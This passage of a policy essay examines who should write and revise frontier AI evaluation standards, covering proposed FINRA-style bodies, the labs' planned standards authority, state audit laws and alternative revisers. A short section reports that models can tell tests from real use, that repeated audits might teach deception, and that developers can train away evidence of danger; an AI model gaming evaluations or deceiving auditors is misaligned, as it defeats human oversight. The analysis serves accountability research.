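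The Commission's refusal to accept 42001 is therefore the most encouraging evidence so far, but it came before any company had built its compliance around a European standard. By the time of a revision, thousands of companies will have done so and will share an interest in keeping the existing text, like the bondholders who benefited from Britain's Retail Prices Index.

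## The American plans for a frontier AI standards body

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. In mid-2026, AI companies and the Trump administration discussed creating a body to test the most capable models. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. The administration's plan stalled. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body without government oversight, but they don't appear to have launched it by early December.

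### The June order and the July proposal

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. The process measures models' advanced cyber abilities and helps decide which models the arrangement covers. Because the process is classified, outsiders can't check whether a later revision favors a particular company.

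Later that month the government acted without any agreed procedure. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. OpenAI agreed to offer its next model only to partners the government had vetted.

On July 14 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a permanent body:

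- Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market.
- The body would choose benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier", and would update them regularly. Other models would be exempt.
- It would revise its safety tests perhaps every quarter and replace saturated ones. It would begin by consulting the labs on the tests and later write secret ones without them.
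- Most of the money would come from industry, and the federal government would oversee the body.
- If the risks became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

Demis Hassabis told Axios that independent members should make up a majority of the board and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

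Hassabis treats revision as a routine part of testing, which is a strength, but he doesn't explain how the body would compare results from before and after a revision. If it replaced its tests every quarter, a company whose model failed in July would want to know whether its rival had passed an easier version in March. The body would also choose the benchmarks that determine which companies it regulates, so companies would have a reason to influence that choice as well as the tests.

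Rival executives quickly backed the idea. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of Block and Box among its supporters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that other lab leaders preferred different approaches. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block a model's release, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international forum.

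### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit, funded by its members' fees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Most brokers that deal with the public have to belong, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

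*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) counts 12 public governors and 10 industry governors on FINRA's board. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. The board appoints the public governors from candidates chosen by its nominating committee, and neither the president nor the SEC appoints any of them.

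Firms pay fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. A firm that dislikes a rule still has to pay, as with the levy that funds FASB.

Changing a rule usually takes four steps:

1. FINRA's staff draft the change and the board approves it, often after asking for comments.
2. FINRA files the proposal and its reasons with the SEC, which publishes them and invites comments from the public.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the SEC must approve the change, reject it or open a longer review. It can extend this period to 90 days. A longer review can bring the total to 240 days.
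4. The SEC must approve a change that is consistent with securities law. If it misses the deadline, the change counts as approved.

Some rule changes, including many fee changes, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative, but it rarely does.

This process would be too slow for Hassabis's quarterly revisions if every new test counted as a rule. A dispute lasting 240 days would still be going on when the next two revisions were due. An AI standards body could avoid this by following FINRA's approach to licensing exams for brokers. FINRA files the outline of topics with the SEC and publishes it, but keeps the questions secret, though the SEC can inspect them. The AI body could ask for approval of what it tests and how it scores the results, then replace individual questions whenever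 it needed to.

### The Treasury plan

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one. Claims Journal's version of the report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), cites unnamed people who said the new regulator would report to the SEC. Technology companies and Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-driven cyberattacks, would together have more say in setting safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded.

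It is not even clear who would supervise the body. Gadinis describes the Treasury's plan as one for a body that would report to a Treasury official. Thomas notes that the SEC has the most experience supervising bodies like FINRA but lacks the expertise to test a model for biological or cyber threats.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed Senator Dave McCormick as a supporter of the idea in August, but a draft executive order to create the body never got enough support inside the administration. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) that officials had in effect shelved the order by the end of the summer. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. Both explanations, too little support inside the administration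 and opposition from outside it, come from unnamed sources, and both could be right.

By mid-September Trump was openly hostile to a regulator. He called warnings about AI "hoaxes" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting since July. In September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported on the talks. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two on an idea based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

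Nearly everything else known about the plan comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on September 24, which other outlets then summarized. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but the White House reportedly told them to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

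In 李's account, SAFA would have four main jobs:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how labs should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The group didn't expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or most developers of open models, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

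Possible leaders included the investor David Friedberg, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, President Biden's science adviser Arati Prabhakar, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026. 财联社 reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a lead investor in the company behind Chatbot Arena. The group hadn't approached everyone on its list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

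The two candidates for scientific adviser, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, know the subject very well. Barnes runs METR, which already evaluates the three companies' models. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's AI testing center. Either could help SAFA write a demanding standard, but each would first have to deal with a conflict of interest, which shows how small the pool of experts is.

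The plan keeps much less of FINRA than the comparison suggests:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary, later required for release in the US | Undecided |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent majority | Not reported |
| Who pays | Members, through compulsory fees | Mostly industry | Not reported |
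| Who approves a revision | SEC | Not specified | No government body |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | A failed model could eventually be kept off the US market | Not reported |

The main features that remain are industry control and a focus on detailed rules. Without a public supervisor, compulsory fees or penalties, SAFA would be closer to the British Bankers' Association, which left LIBOR almost unchanged in 2008 despite widespread doubts about it. Strong independent governors could make SAFA much better than that, but the three companies would choose the first governors, and no outsider could reject their choices.

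The same companies, with Microsoft, founded a similar body in 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on safety and common standards, with a safety fund of more than $10 million. One person who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organizations, without solving the problem. SAFA would be more powerful than the forum, though, because it would certify auditors.

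### CAISI and Trump v. Slaughter

The obvious public supervisor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing center in the Commerce Department that was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI tests new models under voluntary agreements with developers. CEPA notes that it has shared this work with the classified process since June.

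CAISI has experienced staff but is in a weak position. Some members of the SAFA working group thought CAISI might not have the resources to test increasingly complex models. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned three months after he was appointed, according to the trade publication Capacity. Thomas would build a regulator around the part of CAISI that evaluates models, and move that part out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but doesn't regulate.

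Congress can no longer prevent a firing like Erika McEntarfer's at a federal supervisor just by writing stronger job protection into a statute. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed her removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court sided with him in June 2026 in Trump v. Slaughter, so the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve.

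Gadinis concludes that the labs should set up an independent standards board like the accounting boards, with auditors to check compliance. Thomas would keep a federal supervisor but rely on a private board for independence. The president couldn't fire the board's members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

A private board is probably harder for a president to capture than an agency. But if the board's rules need a supervisor's approval, the president can fire a supervisor who approves rules the president dislikes. Thomas proposes to limit this power by requiring the supervisor to give reasons for changing a rule, stay within subjects listed in the law, and defend its decision in court if challenged. These limits would slow political interference and make it visible, much as the published steps for revising accounting standards do.

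### State laws that need a standard

Several states have moved ahead of the federal government. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

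Gadinis wrote in September that California had just registered the inspectors, and asked what they were supposed to inspect against. Without a common standard, an auditor can check little more than whether a company kept its own promises. Suppose one developer promises to test each model for biological risks before release, and another also promises to repeat the test every month. If both test before release but the second misses a month, it fails its audit despite having done more testing, so companies would learn to promise less.

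This could give SAFA influence without a federal law. If it launches in early 2027, it could have the only detailed standard ready when the Illinois audits begin. Auditors would want to use that standard, because following a recognized one is easier to defend than inventing their own. SAFA would also certify auditors, so a body founded by three labs could both write the standard and choose who can check those labs against it. American financial auditors largely policed themselves until Enron collapsed, after which Congress created a separate board to inspect them.

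A state could prevent this by certifying auditors itself, or by approving each version of SAFA's standard before its auditors can use it. The second option would work much like the European Commission's citation of harmonised standards. It would also prevent SAFA's revisions from changing what state law requires without the state's approval.

### What evaluators inside the labs can publish

An audit also depends on what the lab lets the auditor see and publish. In July 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reported that companies granted access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under nondisclosure agreements. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published the article. Two of the three authors used to lead AI work at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

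The terms have since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

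OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

In November, in its first major assessment under the new terms, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of faster research methods could be dangerous to publish. But readers have to trust METR's judgment about the evidence they can't see.

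METR also concluded that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration, so an evaluator that depends on a lab for access was able to contradict that lab publicly. This is encouraging, although the access still rests on a voluntary agreement. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to enter a bank, and they keep that right after a critical report.

A standards body could set common rules limiting what labs redact. It might let labs remove technical details but not conclusions, and have a third party with access to the full report confirm that the public version isn't misleading. If SAFA wrote those rules, the labs would again be deciding how much outsiders could learn about them.

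### The charge that the labs are forming a cartel

On September 13, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of using safety as a cover for forming a "cartel". He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

Cohere competes with the three labs, so Gomez has an interest too, but the concern is reasonable. Suppose complying with a standard costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 4% for one that takes in $250 million. An established company may therefore gain from a costly standard even if it must also comply.

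Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which answers part of the objection. A bank or hospital might still insist on a model that SAFA had cleared, and a small company approaching the frontier would have to meet rules it hadn't helped write. Developers of open models could face the same problem under SAFA's reported plan.

Thomas points out that a strict rule usually burdens some companies more than others, so at least one member will want it enforced. Rivalry keeps MLPerf's chip companies honest in the same way. It would help Gomez less, because the members might all agree on a rule that mainly hurts companies outside the group. Thomas's other safeguards would help him more. Thomas wants public governors to outnumber industry governors, and members to elect the industry governors instead of each getting a seat. He would also have the supervisor define a frontier developer, because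 the existing members could otherwise choose a definition that suits them, but SAFA would have no supervisor.

Antitrust law gives excluded companies some protection. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the American electrical code and vote at its annual meeting against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable even though they had technically followed the association's rules. The case shows that companies can swing a vote by recruiting voters, and that a remedy may take eight years, far too long for an AI company waiting to release a model.

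Antitrust law also limits what SAFA could do. Competitors can usually agree on safety standards, but agreeing to slow development or delay products is much riskier legally. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be able to coordinate a slowdown. Thomas therefore wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety work, and suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act in the meantime. A body without government involvement would have neither protection, so it may limit itself to mild rules about paperwork and reporting.

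### Money from the companies being tested

Nguyen and colleagues raise a different objection, about funding. They compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They doubt that a public majority on the board would solve this problem, because public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. They also expect other governments to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American companies as the authority on international standards.

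The plans would separate the work by function. Only funders outside the AI industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, because every evaluator would use the same ones.

Hassabis answers this kind of objection by saying that most of the money will have to come from industry because talent and computing power are expensive. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. Fifty of them would cost almost as much as FASB's whole budget, before any spending on computers. But writing a standard takes far fewer people and computers than testing every model against it, so the cost is a stronger argument for having industry fund the testing than for having it fund the standard.

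A rule against all industry money may also be stricter than necessary. FASB's compulsory fee has worked fairly well, and Thomas proposes a similar one for AI. Companies that sell computing power would pay it and pass it on to their customers, and the law would set a minimum and a maximum. No single lab could cut the body's income after a revision it disliked, and users of foreign models on American computers would also contribute.

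SAFA can't adopt this solution by itself, because only a government can impose a compulsory charge. With three founders paying equal shares, SAFA would lose a third of its budget if one left. The companies could reduce this risk by paying several years' contributions in advance into a fund they can't withdraw from.

### The constitutional problem

A compulsory body would face a challenge in court. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) explains that Congress generally can't give a private group power over unwilling companies unless public officials keep the final say. More coercive powers require closer supervision.

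FINRA has already run into this limit. In Alpine Securities v. FINRA, a federal appeals court found in 2024 that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. For an AI standards body, the comparable decision would be blocking a model that a company had spent billions of dollars developing.

Courts have also questioned who controls revisions. In 2020 Congress created a private authority, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, to write safety rules for horse racing. Two years later an appeals court ruled against the arrangement because the commission could approve or reject the rules but couldn't change them. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks.

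Frazier worries that supervision tends to grow. The SEC originally played a small role in the self-regulation of stock markets. One of its early chairmen compared that role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Congress expanded the agency's powers in 1975 after gaps appeared in self-regulation. An AI standards body designed to move quickly could gradually acquire the approvals and appeals that make government agencies slow.

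The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) replies that frontier AI moves much faster than ordinary federal rulemaking, so a supervised private body may still be the best option. Thomas similarly argues that Congress could in theory give an agency the same high salaries, industry funding and fast procedures, but in practice has given them only to self-regulatory organizations.

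The bigger difficulty is how the constitutional limits interact with the Slaughter ruling. A compulsory private body needs a public official who can reject its revisions, and perhaps rewrite them, and the president can now fire that official. Fixed terms would protect the board's members, but the official could still reject the rules they write. A voluntary body like SAFA avoids both problems because it has no legal power, but this also means that a lab that disliked a revision could ignore it or leave.

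Frazier would divide the work among several small private bodies, each supervised by the agency that already handles the subject. One on cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one on biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set minimum requirements and decide which models count as frontier. Private bodies could update technical tests continuously, but a federal agency would either make any decision to block a model or promptly review it before it took effect.

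This would make it harder for one company or official to capture the whole system. It would also let a developer look for the most lenient evaluator, as American banks once did with their regulators. Frazier recognizes this danger and relies on CAISI's minimum requirements to prevent it. CAISI, whose leaders serve at the president's pleasure, would then hold the most important power over revision, because it could change both the requirements and the list of models they apply to.

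## Where AI evaluation differs, and proposals for who should revise it

Price indexes, units and accounting standards are good guides for AI evaluation only if they face similar enough problems. AI evaluation differs from them in at least five important ways, and each difference changes what a reviser of AI tests would need.

### Five differences from the older measures

AI evaluation differs from weighing an object because developers can train a model towards the test, or train it to stay just below a legal limit. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that a numerical limit on risk becomes a target, because a company that finds compliance expensive will go as close to the limit as it can.

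Companies adapt to older measures too. Hundreds of them let employees finish earning stock options early to avoid FASB's 2004 rule. AI evaluation is more vulnerable in one respect, because a developer can remove the evidence of a danger without removing the danger. Suppose auditors send a model 500 dangerous requests and it helps with 20 of them. If the company trains it to refuse those 20, the same 500 requests will produce no failures, but a new set might still produce nearly 20. The reviser therefore needs new requests for every retest. Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to report the original failures even if the company has fixed them.

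A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell test transcripts from real use, though not as well as people could. Manheim and colleagues worry that repeatedly testing a model against simple audits could teach it to deceive the auditors, but they say it is unclear to what extent this will happen.

Carmakers have exploited the same weakness. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognize a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it, and researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. AI evaluators can similarly compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use. This comparison doesn't help much with abilities that nobody should be using, such as designing a pathogen. For those, evaluators can test a version of the model without its safety training,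 as Manheim and colleagues recommend. Usually only the developer has that version, so the reviser needs a right of access to it.

AI evaluation has no fixed reference like Planck's constant, but neither do price indexes or accounting, and evaluators can still link old and new tests by running the same open-weight models on both. Linking scores doesn't help, though, without agreement on what the tests measure, which is harder to achieve. Economists argue about how to measure the cost of living but roughly agree on what it is, while AI developers and governments use words like "safety" and "reasoning" for many different things.

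AI tests also age much faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gave nine months' notice of its new weights, longer than METR's January 2026 tasks stayed useful for testing the best models. A reviser can cope by consulting slowly on how to write and score tests, then replacing individual questions quickly, as FINRA does with its licensing exams.

This works if models simply get better at known tasks. Manheim and colleagues give an example where it would have failed. In early 2023, AutoGPT and similar programs connected several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, which no internal audit had tested for beforehand. A reviser therefore needs an emergency power to add tests. The IASB's weekend rule change in 2008 shows how interested parties can exploit such a power, so an emergency test should lapse after a few months unless the reviser confirms it through the full procedure.

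Finally, a few AI companies hold most of the expertise and computing power. Accounting boards face a similar problem, which they handle by hiring people from industry and requiring them to cut their ties to it. The problem is probably worse in AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that the United States lacks the capacity to fully characterize how AI systems behave.

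Outsiders have still done useful work when labs gave them access. Gadinis notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting around the model's safeguards. METR spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four labs. Outside evaluation may therefore be limited more by access than by talent. Nguyen and colleagues propose putting each lab's funding and model access into the same multiyear agreement, so that the lab couldn't quietly withdraw either. They also propose that evaluators with different strengths work together, such as RAND, which has experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

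### Abdu and Jacobs on the authority of evaluations

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) center their critique on the lack of agreement about what tests measure. They argue that companies and governments talk about evaluations as if they were standards, which gives the evaluations an authority they haven't earned.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a standard as a way to carry out a technical process that experts agree on and a recognized body typically approves and publishes. In other fields, people agree on a standard first and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. In AI, somebody publishes a test, and companies and officials treat it as the standard. There is little agreement on which test suits which purpose, so a company can choose one that makes its model look good.

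Abdu and Jacobs think this gives AI experts authority over subjects they may know little about. GPT-4's passing score on the bar exam was widely reported, but a lawyer's job is very different from the exam. The AI platform Hugging Face has a safety leaderboard with checkboxes for "Ethics" and "Fairness". Somebody had to decide what counts as fair, and readers can't see that decision from a score.

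Abdu and Jacobs also think companies use the comparison with standards to delay regulation. In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that testing was much less developed for AI than for airplanes and cars, and that research on measurement needed funding. They read his testimony as an argument for postponing rules and keeping industry experts in charge. This is a little unfair to Amodei, because he was right that the tests were immature, and in 2026 he called for a federal agency with the power to block a model's release.

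Most of their evidence consists of company web pages, testimony and policy documents. It shows how people talk about evaluations, but not that this talk led a government to make a worse decision. Their stronger argument is that if officials choose a test before anyone has agreed on what it is for, the people who wrote the test have in effect made the policy.

Formal standards don't always deserve their authority either, as Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge. Powerful companies have backed complicated standards to keep competitors out, and since about the 1980s small groups of firms have written standards faster by leaving out other interests. Europe's AI committee follows formal voting rules, but industry has a majority on the national committees that publish their membership. Mueller (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that careful institutional design and government support can manage the risk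 of capture.

Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations, and they want experts in the relevant harm and people affected by AI to help write both. This is sensible, but full consensus may take too long when a capability is dangerous, as the European committee's two missed deadlines suggest. A shorter document could meet much of their objection by stating which harm a test concerns, how much help from a model is too much, and who may change the test.

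### A contested replacement

The US government has begun using tests to assign AI models to official categories. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses the classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

The label has little effect so far because the arrangement is voluntary and the order disclaims any power to require licenses, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark like this one.

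Suppose a legislature has now taken that step. Its law requires an outside audit before the release of any model that can complete, half the time, cyberattacks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. The existing test has no task longer than 16 hours, and the leading models complete nearly all of them. The proposed replacement has much longer tasks:

| | Old test, share of tasks completed | New test, estimated time horizon |
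|---|---|---|
| Company A | 96% | 22 hours |
| Company B | 97% | 31 hours |
| Company C | 97% | 55 hours |

Only C's model is over the threshold, and C plans to release it in ten weeks.

C can reasonably question its figure. Timing people on very long tasks is expensive, so the evaluators probably estimated many of the human times. If those estimates are 40% too high, C's true figure is about 39 hours and the law doesn't apply.

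C can also ask how the evaluators chose the tasks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two equally good models that each solve half of all possible tasks. A test made only of tasks that the first solves and the second fails would score them at 100% and 0%. The paper argues that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, has a similar bias because its makers kept only questions that five particular models got wrong. If the designers of the new cyberattack test picked tasks that A's and B's models had failed, the test may understate how dangerous those two models are.

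Linking would answer some of these doubts. Suppose several open-weight models average 8 hours on the old test and 10 hours on the new one, a ratio of 1.25. Dividing C's 55 hours by 1.25 gives 44 hours, which is still over the threshold. But a ratio measured on models that score around 8 to 10 hours may not hold for a model that scores 55.

A and B also have a stake, because they gain if an audit delays C, although their own next models may soon need an audit. It is also hard to choose how much notice to give. Several months' notice lets C release its model before the new test applies, but a few days is too short for anyone outside to check the test. If C sees the tasks in advance, it can train its model to fail them.

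Each of these five possible revisers would handle the dispute differently:

| | Who revises | Who pays | Main check on the reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private board | Full-time members without ties to the labs | A foundation, if it copies the accounting boards | Regulators can veto appointments |
| Audit standards board | Not settled | Not settled | Open work, and cooperation with regulators |
| Public office | Career staff under an appointed head | Taxpayers | Legislature and courts |
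| International body | Experts elected by states | Member states | A vote of the states |
| Community-run testing | Many contributors and reviewers | Fees, public money and forfeited deposits | Publication of old tests |

### A private board

Gadinis thinks the labs have already built much of what a regulator would want. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. In his view, the missing parts are a written standard and outside auditors to check that companies follow it. He doubts that corporate structure alone can restrain a lab, because OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to be a check on its chief executive and failed.

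He also claims that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own system almost intact, and offers this as evidence that self-governance works. But a law that copies the procedures of the companies it regulates is also a reason to look for capture.

His board would probably vote on the new cyberattack test after a public consultation. If the consultation took several months, as it usually does in accounting, C would release its model before the vote. Regulators couldn't veto the test, because they would have power only over appointments to the board. But they could refuse to use it when applying the law, so C would have good reason to lobby them.

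The strongest objection concerns how the law would adopt the board's tests. If adoption is automatic, a private group decides which companies need an audit, and American courts might not allow that. Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation opposes even FINRA because, he argues, "the presidency can't be privatized". If a federal official has to approve each test instead, the president can fire that official.

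The auditors might not be independent either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that developers have a conflict of interest when they choose their own auditors. It argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, under which an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money.

### An audit standards board

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent AI Audit Standards Board, because one-off standards quickly go out of date and often conflict with each other. Auditors would examine how a company works as well as its finished models, for instance by surveying employees about risks or checking whether the company has a clear procedure for stopping training.

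The journal version, *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025), accepts that the proposed board's structure, funding and governance will be critical, but leaves them to a coalition of AI companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies. It also concedes that the board wouldn't solve regulatory capture by itself. The main objection is that the proposal leaves open the choices that determine how easily the board could be captured, and the companies would help make those choices.

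Their most useful idea for the dispute over C's model is that an audit should establish facts and leave the consequences to others. An audit that finds a company insolvent has not failed. The board could report that C's model reached 55 hours, explain the doubts about the human times, and let a regulator decide whether the law applied. C would then have less reason to attack the board.

But Manheim and colleagues also want standards groups to set tests that a model must pass before release, and C would lobby a board with that power as hard as it could. The proposal doesn't specify how much notice C would get or who could stop the change. If all three companies had votes, A and B might support the new test to delay C, or all three might reject it because A and B expect to cross the same threshold soon.

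### A public office

A government could give the job of revision to an office like a statistics agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set binding safety standards and develop them in cycles with industry and independent experts. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in the country's approach, including the lack of a legal right of access to models and of a power to stop dangerous work.

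In the example, the head of the office would make the decision on the advice of career staff and publish all three companies' results on both tests. C could challenge the decision in court, and the legislature could change the threshold.

The office could avoid much of the notice problem by announcing a rule for replacing tests long before anyone knew whom it would hurt. For example, it might promise to replace any test within 60 days once three companies' models scored above 95%. The new test would then apply before C's release date, and C couldn't fairly complain of a surprise.

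The strongest American objection is that, since Trump v. Slaughter, the president could fire the head of the office before the test took effect. The law firm Jones Day (2026) explains that the Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of the tradition of independent monetary policy. A new AI office would have no such tradition.

A president could use this power to help or hurt C. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI auditing, told Fortune (2026) that evaluations are "a policy tool" and that she feared the administration wanted to own them. The objection is weaker in countries where the law can still protect the head of such an office from dismissal.

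### An international body

Smaller countries have a different problem. On December 6, 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory testing because he worried that Britain could lose access to the newest models. He said an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China.

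A company would find it much harder to avoid a test that many countries required. The International Panel on the Information Environment's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025) calls for a worldwide approach, partly because current audits rarely involve independent auditors. States that copied the Metre Convention would pay fixed shares of the cost, vote on general rules and elect a committee of experts.

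The General Conference on Weights and Measures meets only every few years, so the experts would have to decide on the new cyberattack test themselves. They could give a month or two's notice under rules the states had already approved. A majority of states could overturn the decision later, but C's home country could not veto it.

That country could leave, though, or tell its companies to refuse access. Governments cooperated on the kilogram partly because none stood to gain from a different definition. The United States and China are competing over AI, and a test without their companies' models would be nearly useless. Cyberattacks are especially difficult for this kind of body because the hardest tasks might reveal methods that governments use themselves. An expert committee could more easily agree on tests for risks that involve fewer secrets.

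### Community-run testing

Wohnig and colleagues want to spread the work so widely that no small group controls it. Their prototype, PeerBench, works like this:

1. A contributor puts down a deposit and submits a private test, along with a program that scores the answers. The system records a cryptographic fingerprint of both, so any later change is detectable.
2. Every registered model takes the test once.
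3. At least three reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2.
4. The ratings and the contributor's reputation determine how much the test counts towards a model's overall score.
5. As new tests arrive, the central server retires old ones and publishes them with the models' answers. Retired tests don't count towards later scores.

The weight of a test is:

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100))

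Suppose a contributor has a reputation of 200 and reviewers rate a new test at −0.5. Its weight is −0.35 + 0.6 = 0.25, so a test that reviewers rated poorly still affects the ranking. Reviewers can also see one another's ratings and gain reputation by agreeing with the consensus, which encourages them to copy. Wohnig and colleagues say the formula is open to change, and it would be fairly easy to fix both problems.

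Comparing results over time is harder. Models that arrive at different times take different tests. A model's overall score is a weighted average, so it can fall just because harder tests replaced easier ones. Wohnig and colleagues could test all models at once, but then scores from different rounds would be less comparable. They plan to offer both methods and label each score. A law that used a fixed score as its threshold would still become more lenient whenever the tests got harder.

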